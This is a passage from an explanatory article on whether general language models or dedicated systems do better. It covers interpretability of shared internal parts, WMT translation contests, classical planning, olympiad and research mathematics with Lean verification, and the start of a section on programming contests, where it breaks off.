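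Even within language, the amount of sharing depends on which tasks researchers compare. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found common units for several kinds of grammatical agreement. But *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that the circuits for five tasks testing knowledge of language itself did not overlap especially strongly. That counts against a single language region, although each circuit tended to work better on the other language tasks than on tasks such as reasoning.

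### A switch for translation

In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start translation. They gave Gemma-2-2B 98 sentences to translate from English into Chinese and found 1,004 features that were active for at least 60% of the sentences. They kept only the 45 whose effects on the model pointed in nearly the same direction.

Ablating the selected features in one late layer raised the share of unfaithful outputs by 48 percentage points. Unfaithful outputs included text in the wrong language, empty answers and repetitions of the English. Doubling the activation of a single feature cut their share from 19% to 10% for Chinese and from 42% to 29% for Arabic, although the researchers had found the feature using only Chinese.

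The feature seems to help the model start translating. When Wu and colleagues amplified it, the model more often began with a phrase such as "Translation:". But the feature doesn't explain how the model finds the right Chinese or Arabic words. Shao and colleagues' training experiments also separated starting a translation from getting it right, since their model trained without bilingual data often didn't translate at all, and translated badly when it did.

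The researchers also used the features to choose training examples for larger models, picking sentences that activated the features weakly. This worked well for a larger Gemma model but gave no clear advantage for a Llama model. Different model families may therefore have different switches, though this test is indirect.

### What "experts" are

Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sounds like a return to modules. In these models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

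$$y = \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight, which is zero for every expert that the router did not select. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, selects 8 of 128 experts in each layer. The main purpose is to save computation, since most of the parameters are idle for any one token.

The experts and the router in a mixture-of-experts model learn together, as parts of one network, from the same next-token objective. Nobody builds an expert for biology or law. Each expert is only one piece of one layer, so it can't work as a separate model, unlike the specialist models that DeepSeek trained separately and then distilled into DeepSeek-V4.

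Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the passages on which each had the largest effect. Most had a narrow function. One in an early layer handled chemical word endings such as "-amine", another continued phrases such as "boots and the like", and one in a late layer closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. A few were closer to subject specialists, including one for patents and legal documents and one for the administrative geography of Iran.

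To test the labels, the researchers had a language model write new sentences meant to activate each of 30 experts in OLMoE, a small open model, and then checked the sentences by hand. In most cases the expert was among the top eight in its layer at promoting the expected word. They also report that the experts were inactive on 80% of sentences written for other experts. This is weak evidence for the labels, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so a randomly chosen expert would be inactive about 88% of the time.

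Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied three mixture-of-experts models on questions from nine subject areas, including mathematics, law and biology. The routers mostly favoured the same experts whatever the subject. In the layers the researchers highlight, two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the total routing weight. When they blocked this group in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer in more than a third of cases.

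They did not block random experts for comparison, so some of this damage might come from blocking any experts in the layer. They also generally recorded the router's choices at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token may well be the same for every subject, which would exaggerate the agreement. Still, Wang and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues both conclude that experts don't usually divide the work by subject. Neither study included the largest mixture-of-experts models.

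### Learned parts and engineered modules

Training seems to produce specialised parts, but they differ from the modules of early AI. The engineers of a rule-based translation system could say where its grammar module ended and what it passed on. In Han and colleagues' models, the neurons for different kinds of reasoning are mixed together in the same layers, and all of them add to the same hidden state. The parts are only partly separate, and skills are hard to separate from one another, as the attempt to turn a small Llama model into a Python specialist showed. Parts can also be useful outside their apparent subject. For example, the addition feature helps with citations.

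The evidence suggests that similar tasks share much of their internal machinery and very different tasks share less, though some small operations, such as copying a word or adding two digits, serve many purposes. Whether researchers could disable translation and leave arithmetic and planning intact is still uncertain, because Han and colleagues' 46 tasks included neither translation nor long-range planning.

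These methods have explained only a small part of any large model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, without explaining how the model computes them. In the French version of the "small" example, a crucial step from "opposite" to "large" seems to depend on those patterns. Most of the experiments used short prompts with answers of a word or two, whereas a leading model in 2026 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to prove a theorem or repair a program.

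## Special-purpose systems against general models in translation and planning

Comparing two finished systems can show which does better on a particular test and what each costs, but it can't easily show why one does better. Google doesn't publish the size or training cost of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so if Gemini translates better than a network with 7 billion parameters, the cause could be broad training, size, better data or the extra computation it uses on each answer. Similarly, a specialist system could do better because its developers put more work into one field.

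### From dedicated networks to adapted general models

WMT, an annual machine translation conference, has compared translation systems since 2006. The organisers collect new texts, teams submit translations of them, and people judge the results. From about 2016, the strongest entries were neural networks that were built to translate and could do nothing else. Usually, an encoder turned the source sentence into lists of numbers and a decoder wrote the translation from them. Developers trained both parts together on sentences paired with their translations, so these systems needed no grammar modules.

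General models had changed the contest by 2024, when Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here but ...". A year later, almost every team used a large language model. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that 23 entries trained an existing model further and eight used only prompts. The most popular starting points were Qwen, EuroLLM and Gemma, all general models. A few entries still used the encoder-decoder design, including two from Charles University with fewer than a billion parameters.

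The 2025 contest compared 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added 24, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and three online translation services. The organisers used software to pick out news, speech and social media texts that would be hard to translate. People could not judge all 60, so automatic scores determined which ones they judged. For most of the 15 language pairs that people judged, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score.

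Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and was in the leading group for 14 language pairs. The human translations were in the leading group for only six of the 15 pairs, but they could still win by a wide margin. From English into Icelandic, the human translation scored 20 points higher than Gemini's.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter Tencent Hunyuan model fine-tuned for translation, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. But human judges placed it well below the top systems. Among small open models, which WMT ranks separately, it was in the leading group for ten language pairs.

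One reason for such a fall is that developers can optimise a system for the same kind of score later used to rank it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the automatic ranking may favour systems that write several translations and use an automatic score to choose between them. The organisers' summary lists no such step for Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the system's training included preference tuning, which can have a similar effect if developers use an automatic score to choose the preferred translations.

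The older automatic scores have also become poor at telling good translations apart. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took eight translations of each of about 200 texts from the 2025 contest and compared several automatic rankings with the human one. The best of the older scores had a Kendall rank correlation with the human ranking of only 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. Large language models that compared the translations in pairs reached 0.23 and 0.31, which is still a weak match.

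Some small specialist models won individual contests judged by humans. Algharb, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, ranked first for translation from English into Chinese. Small models are also cheaper to run. The organisers paid about $251 to translate the main test set with Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because the model wrote out long reasoning. GPT-4.1 cost $32, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cost an estimated $2.

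Even the leading systems had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms, complex grammar and, in some languages, gender agreement. Fiction was the easiest type of text to translate and speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Several models also couldn't reliably translate a whole document at once. Claude 4, for example, did so for only 67.5% of the documents, and the organisers had to give it the rest one paragraph at a time.

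### Translation in 2026

For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) added instructions to each text, such as a glossary to follow or a request for a formal tone, and counted failures to follow them as errors. It also planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. The comparisons below come from automatic judges. These judges are mostly newer and better than the ones that misjudged Shy-hunyuan-MT, but small differences between systems still mean little.

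In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team compares its latest translation models with leading general ones. Its largest model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports these scores out of 100 on texts from the 2026 contest, covering 20 language pairs:

| System | Type | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Translation model | 85.6 | 81.1 |
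| GPT-6.1-Sol | General, with reasoning | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General, with reasoning | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General, with reasoning | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General, with reasoning | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General, no reasoning | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | Translation service | 66.5 | 67.0 |

The first score is the average from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and an older Qwen model, so DeepSeek's model partly graded its own work. But the second score comes from an OpenAI model, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still ranks above GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Tencent's small translation model is almost level with those two on the second score. Reasoning raised the DeepSeek model's first score by nearly nine points, so part of the general models' lead comes from extra computation during translation.

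Other specialists came similarly close to much larger models. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Lumen, Alibaba's entry, which began as the 14-billion-parameter general model Qwen3-14B. The developers trained it further on multilingual text, fine-tuned it on translations and instructions, rewarded it for translations that a judge preferred, and finally trained it to imitate how a larger Qwen model handles instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, Lumen averaged 4.60, compared with 4.63 for GPT-5.5 and 4.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

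The DeepSeek model that graded this comparison also provided the reward during Lumen's training, which may have inflated Lumen's score. An independent ranking partly eases this concern. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to find errors in the contest's translations. Lumen's average rank across language pairs was 4.5, compared with 4.6 for GPT-5.5 and 10.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wu, Troshin and colleagues' entry, which used only general models with no translation training, had an average rank of 5.0. In that entry, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each revised a translation seven times, then Gemini picked the best version.

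Oddly, machine translations that people had corrected came top in that ranking, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged only 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may really be more polished, or that the judge may score translations lower when they depart from the structure of the source. That bias would also favour machine translations over human ones.

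The clearest evidence about specialisation comes from *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), which compares a translation model with Command A+, Cohere's general model built on the same foundation. The team concentrated the translation training on difficult documents, including ones where an early version had made serious errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the translation model scored 83.6 on the 2026 texts and Command A+ 76.5, even though only Command A+ used reasoning. The translation service DeepL scored 81.4 and Google Translate 68.2. The paper discloses that Kocmi, its lead author, also organises the WMT contest.

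This comparison suggests that specialised training still adds something to a general model, but not that a specialist would do as well without the broad training first. A fairer test of whether it would is to give a dedicated translation network the same training budget and as much bilingual text as the general model saw, including the accidental translations in the general model's pretraining data.

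Specialisation can help most where users have unusual requirements. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a contest in translating scientific texts from English into Turkish. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, given a glossary of technical terms, corrected translations better than GPT-5.2. Models were still well behind human experts at following the experts' terminology.

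Both special-purpose systems and general models still make major translation errors. Cohere had people check a strong system's work in nine widely used languages, and they found at least one major error in 24% of segments from the 2026 contest. The rate was 14% for French and 37% for German. The same system had made major errors in 16% of segments from the easier 2024 texts.

### What a classical planner does

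Special-purpose systems and general models are easier to compare in planning than in translation, because a program can check whether a plan works. The special-purpose systems in planning are also not language models.

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. A state is a set of facts. As in STRIPS, each action has preconditions, a delete list and an add list. An action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ if all its preconditions are in $s$, and it leads to the new state

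$$s' = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\big) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

An action produces a new state by removing the facts it makes false and adding the facts it makes true. A plan is a sequence of allowed actions that ends in a state containing every goal fact. In this problem, the planner knows all the facts, and actions never fail.

For example, suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The only action is to move one block, and nothing can be on top of that block or the block it will go on.

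Achieving the goals one at a time doesn't work. If the robot first puts B on C, then A is at the bottom of the tower and can't move. If it instead moves C out of the way and puts A on B, then B can't move until A comes off again. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first step achieves neither goal, but it makes it possible to achieve both.

Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, so a computer can try them all. Ten blocks have about 59 million, so a planner needs a way to choose which to explore first. LAMA, which won a main track of the International Planning Competition in 2008, uses two estimates. One measures the distance to the goal in a simplified problem where actions never make anything false. The other counts landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every plan. In the example, one landmark is that nothing is on top of A. LAMA first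 looks for any working plan, then uses its remaining time to look for plans with fewer or less demanding actions.

Planners like LAMA are special-purpose systems that can't, for example, read an email. But they are general within planning, because the same program can plan how to stack blocks, route trucks or schedule satellites once somebody has written out the facts and actions in a formal language.

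### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has argued that language models can't plan by themselves. A basic language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however hard the problem is, while a real search takes longer on harder problems. Kambhampati therefore thinks that when such a model produces a good plan, it is mostly adapting plans from its training data. He also doubts that a model can correct its own plans, because finding a mistake needs the same kind of reasoning as avoiding it. He proposes using models to suggest plans and reliable outside programs to check them.

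Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues built PlanBench, first released in 2022, to test these ideas. Its best-known part has 600 problems about stacking three to five blocks. A "mystery" version changes the wording, so that, for instance, picking up a block becomes "attack" and stacking becomes "overcome". The structure of the problems stays the same, so a classical planner does equally well on both. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and under 5% of the disguised ones, as expected from Kambhampati's argument.

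OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The original argument about constant work doesn't apply to o1-preview, because it can write a longer chain of thought for a harder problem. But its accuracy fell to 23.6% on problems with more blocks that needed at least 20 steps, and it recognised only 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible. A classical planner solved all the ordinary problems, in about a quarter of a second each.

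In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy eventually fell to zero on every puzzle. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

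Critics soon pointed out problems with the tests. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 disks need 32,767 moves, and the models had to write out each one within a limit on answer length. In a reply written with the help of Claude, Alex Lawsen also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models failed them automatically, and reported that models could write a short program that would solve a large Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct.

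These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles better than they explain the failures on smaller ones. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that needs 31 moves, but it failed a solvable river crossing that needs only 11. The length of the answer can't explain that difference, but familiarity might, since the Tower of Hanoi is much more common in textbooks and on the web than that river crossing with several pairs of people. The puzzles also differ in other ways.

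In November 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp ran a stronger comparison, testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 against LAMA on problems from a recent planning competition. They gave the models the formal descriptions and checked every plan with a program. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard problems as LAMA. When the researchers replaced the names in the problems with meaningless ones, all three language models solved fewer, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. LAMA's results didn't change because it doesn't use the meaning of the names.

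This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan, but it doesn't show that they beat classical planners in general. LAMA was 17 years old by then, ran on modest hardware and needed no training. Planners of its type can also prove that some problems have no solution. The names still had some effect, which suggests that GPT-5 relied partly on familiar content, as people often do. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer generations of models, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current abilities.

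In a separate 2025 study, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write a planner's distance estimates as Python code specific to one type of problem. The planner solved more new problems with these estimates than with standard ones, and its plans were still guaranteed to be correct. A general model can therefore help with planning even when a dedicated program does the search.

### Formal problems and long real tasks

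People often use "planning" to mean something rather different from solving these puzzles. Suppose a small company wants to move to another office by Friday. Before LAMA can plan the move, somebody must list every item, van and room, and describe exactly what each action does. Much of that information may not exist yet. The movers may be unavailable on Thursday, the lift may break, and the company may not have decided what to do with the old desks.

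A language model can start from a vague request, ask questions, look up prices and revise the plan when something goes wrong. It often doesn't need to work out a long sequence of correct steps in advance, because it can check each result before choosing the next step. Software engineering tests such as Deep-SWE are closer to this kind of work, but their scores depend on programming knowledge and tools as well as planning, so a good score doesn't show that a model could solve a disguised block-stacking problem. A model that can solve that problem could still lose track of its goal halfway through the office move.

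General models have an advantage on long real-world tasks even if they are no better at search, because a classical planner can't attempt most of these tasks until a person or another program writes a formal description of them. Where a complete description already exists and mistakes are expensive, as in routing vehicles around a warehouse, a dedicated planner is usually still cheaper and more reliable.

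### Where dedicated systems still lead

Chess favors a dedicated system for the same reasons, and fast search helps even more. The rules are complete, a computer can simulate a move with very little computation, and every game has a clear result. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, examines millions of positions per second on an ordinary computer. A small neural network estimates who is ahead in each position, and the search program uses those estimates to discard most lines of play. A language model that writes out its reasoning could consider only a tiny fraction as many positions in the same time.

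General models have been weak players by comparison. In the final of a tournament between language models that Kaggle held in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none, and Grok repeatedly blundered away pieces. Newer models may well play better, but to match Stockfish unaided they would have to make up for that enormous difference in search.

Transformers, the design used for language models, can play chess well, so the design isn't the main obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games, using Stockfish's assessments of the positions. Without any search during play, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, though Stockfish remained stronger. The network learned only chess, and its training data depended on Stockfish, which does use search.

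AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, shows that a general method can still produce specialists. It used the same algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. This fits Sutton's argument for search and learning, even though nothing learned in one game transferred to another.

Special-purpose systems have an advantage in protein-structure prediction for a different reason: the relevant data isn't ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, released in 2020, learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment. It also compares a protein with related proteins from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.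 The network uses these patterns to calculate the position of each atom, with a typical error along the protein's backbone of about the width of an atom.

A model trained mostly on web pages is exposed to many descriptions of proteins but few atomic coordinates, and next-token prediction gives it little practice at geometry. A general model can explain what a protein does, or run AlphaFold and interpret the result, without being able to predict the protein's structure as accurately itself.

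Broad prediction can work in biology with the right data. In 2022, researchers at Meta trained a model with up to 15 billion parameters to fill in missing amino acids in many millions of protein sequences. They added a part that predicts structure and called the whole system ESMFold. It didn't need to compare related proteins at prediction time, so it was much faster than AlphaFold 2, but less accurate on average. Its pretraining was broad within biology and included no ordinary language.

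## Special-purpose systems against general models in mathematics and programming

Mathematicians write mostly in ordinary language, so a model trained on text learns from a lot of their work. They can also write proofs in a formal language that a program can check step by step. Developers have therefore both trained general models to write proofs in English and built dedicated systems that search for formal proofs.

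The main contest between special-purpose systems and general models has been the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants write full proofs in two 4.5-hour sessions.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

In 2024, Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with two dedicated systems. The first, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean user states a theorem and then enters commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of remaining goals, and the proof is complete when none are left. A small trusted program called the kernel then checks the proof.

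Suppose the theorem is that for every number $n$ there is a larger prime. A good first tactic is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which defines $p$ as the smallest prime factor of $n! + 1$. (If $n$ is 4, then $n! + 1$ is 25 and $p$ is 5.) The remaining goals are to show that $p$ is prime and that $p$ is larger than $n$. The second follows because dividing $n! + 1$ by any number from 2 to $n$ leaves a remainder of 1.

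*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned to choose tactics. Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. The developers then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

After that, AlphaProof learned from its own attempts, as AlphaZero did. People had written far too few formal problems for this, so a fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. An inaccurate translation was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

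For each position in a proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program uses both to decide which partial proofs to extend. Every tactic costs one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the value of the position is that of the worst branch:

$$G = \min(G_1, G_2, \ldots)$$

If one goal in the prime example needs two more steps and the other needs five, the value is −5 rather than −7. This encourages AlphaProof to split proofs into parts of similar difficulty.

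For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. It generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learned from trying to prove them. On past IMO problems other than geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips, 43.7% with 12 chip-hours of search, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of extra training per problem. Even with this training, it solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

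The second system, AlphaGeometry 2, combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that works out what follows from the points and lines in a diagram. The language model suggests new points to add. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives Problem 4 of that year's contest as an example. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that formed a right angle with two existing points, creating similar triangles needed for the proof. It solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

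Experts translated the other five problems into Lean by hand. Most of those problems also required finding an answer before proving it. Problem 1, for example, asks for every real number $\alpha$ such that, for all positive whole numbers $n$,

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \cdots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$, where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down. A general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested hundreds of candidate answers to problems of this kind, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. "All whole numbers" would be wrong here, because $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 2$ give a sum of 3. The correct answer is the even whole numbers.

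AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each took two to three days of extra training. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. The geometry problem brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

The setup was modular in the old sense, with people translating the problems into formal language and a separate system handling geometry. But it already relied on a general model, Gemini, to supply the training problems and candidate answers. AlphaProof's own network also began with next-token prediction, though on a much narrower range of text than a general model.

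### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, a version of Gemini called Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. OpenAI announced the same score. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI tested its model outside the contest, with the same problems and time limits and no internet or tools.

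Scientific American described OpenAI's model as a general-purpose reasoning model. Google DeepMind's entry was more specialised. It was a general model adapted to mathematics, rather like the fine-tuned translation models at WMT. Its developers had given it extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints about IMO problems.

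Dedicated formal systems still did well at the 2025 contest. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists two that used Lean there. Harmonic's Aristotle reached the gold standard and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver. Unlike in 2024, a general model could now do as well without human translators or days of computation.

The first perfect scores came in 2026:

| Year | System | Points | Gold threshold | Who graded the proofs |
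|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | 35 | OpenAI |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | 29 | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 29 | Other models and human experts |

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, without tools or a scaffold. Three other models judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each seven points.

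Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also reported perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers had graded its model's solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models in two agent scaffolds. Only Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both.

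NVIDIA's entry applied specialised training and heavy search to a weaker model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team started with the general model Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained two more versions of it on proofs. In the first round, the three versions together wrote 384 proofs for each problem. The two trained versions judged each proof 16 times in total, and all three revised the best proofs using the criticisms. The system used no formal prover. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, using about 4,800 GPU-hours.

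Claude Opus 5 did much better with single attempts. The comparison shows that by 2026 a general model could get full marks without a dedicated search system around it, but the two underlying models differ in too many ways for it to show the value of specialised training.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a student can find in a few hours. Research problems may have no short solution, and nobody can tell in advance which methods they need.

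In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly distance 1 apart among $n$ points in a plane. For four points the maximum is five pairs, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and said it had not been trained specifically for mathematics or built to search through proof strategies.

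An early version of OpenAI's next major model, Astra, then produced new results on ten problems, in fields ranging from group theory to cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens used to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of the company's existing model, Sol. People used the same early version of Astra to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote formal versions of the proofs in Lean.

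On October 6, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the number of manuscripts doesn't show how many problems the model solved. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

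The model received most of the problems in a single prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computation. Exceptions included a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

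The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function except the negative even numbers has real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that the October result was "a colossal shock" and that this one was far more shocking.

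Alpöge worked with Claude on this proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he chose a promising direction and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics.

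These results refute the old argument for dedicated provers, which was that text prediction could produce plausible mathematics but not long, correct and original arguments. They don't show how much of the ability came from broad training. OpenAI has not named its October model and Alpöge used an internal one, so outsiders can't tell how much extra mathematical training either received. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof extends little beyond mathematics and programming.

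### Why formal checking still matters

AlphaProof used Lean in its search for proofs and could learn only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted. A general model can write a proof without Lean, but people still have to check whether it is right, which is often hard.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company initially believed the attempt at Problem 2 was probably correct, but concluded that it was wrong after comments from other mathematicians. The October manuscripts had similar problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had formal versions in Lean.

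Using more models as judges doesn't fully solve the problem, since they can share a weakness. During the 2026 olympiad, the judges inside NVIDIA's system scored its work at about 32 points, and a separate panel of models later gave nearly the same total. The official score was 30. Both sets of models had scored the same two proofs too high, and Moshkov and colleagues conclude that this small error came from a shared weakness rather than chance.

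Formal checking matters most when a proof is too long for people to read. The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The day after its release, members of the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified it. They had confirmed that all the files compile, that the final theorem correctly states the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof assumes nothing unproved. Several independently written programs also checked the reasoning. Understanding AI points out that the proof could now be wrong only if all those programs had undetected bugs.

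Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, if a user declares 2 and 3 as natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy or false one. The certifiers therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib.

*Magenta* (2026) describes a system that wrote both informal and formal proofs for the 2026 olympiad. After Lean accepted a proof, another model compared it with the original problem and the informal solution. If that model found a mismatch, the system counted the problem as unsolved, so the final judgement again depended on a model that could make mistakes.

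Even a correct formal proof may not explain much. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in his proof, and mathematicians are now trying to extract a shorter version that people can follow. Lean used to be the environment in which a special-purpose system operated, and is now a tool that a general model uses. It has become less important for finding proofs, at least for the best general models, but more important for establishing that a proof can be trusted.

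### Hand-built selection against learned checking

Programming contests offer another way to compare special-purpose and general methods, because software can check each submission against hidden tests. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was trained on public code and then on contest problems. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem, then used rules its developers had designed to pick at most ten to submit.

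OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system of this type with a newer model that didn't need most of the rules. The paper's main test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their score counts the best result on each subtask.

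The first system, o1-ioi, started from o1, a general reasoning model. OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems, then built the following procedure around it:

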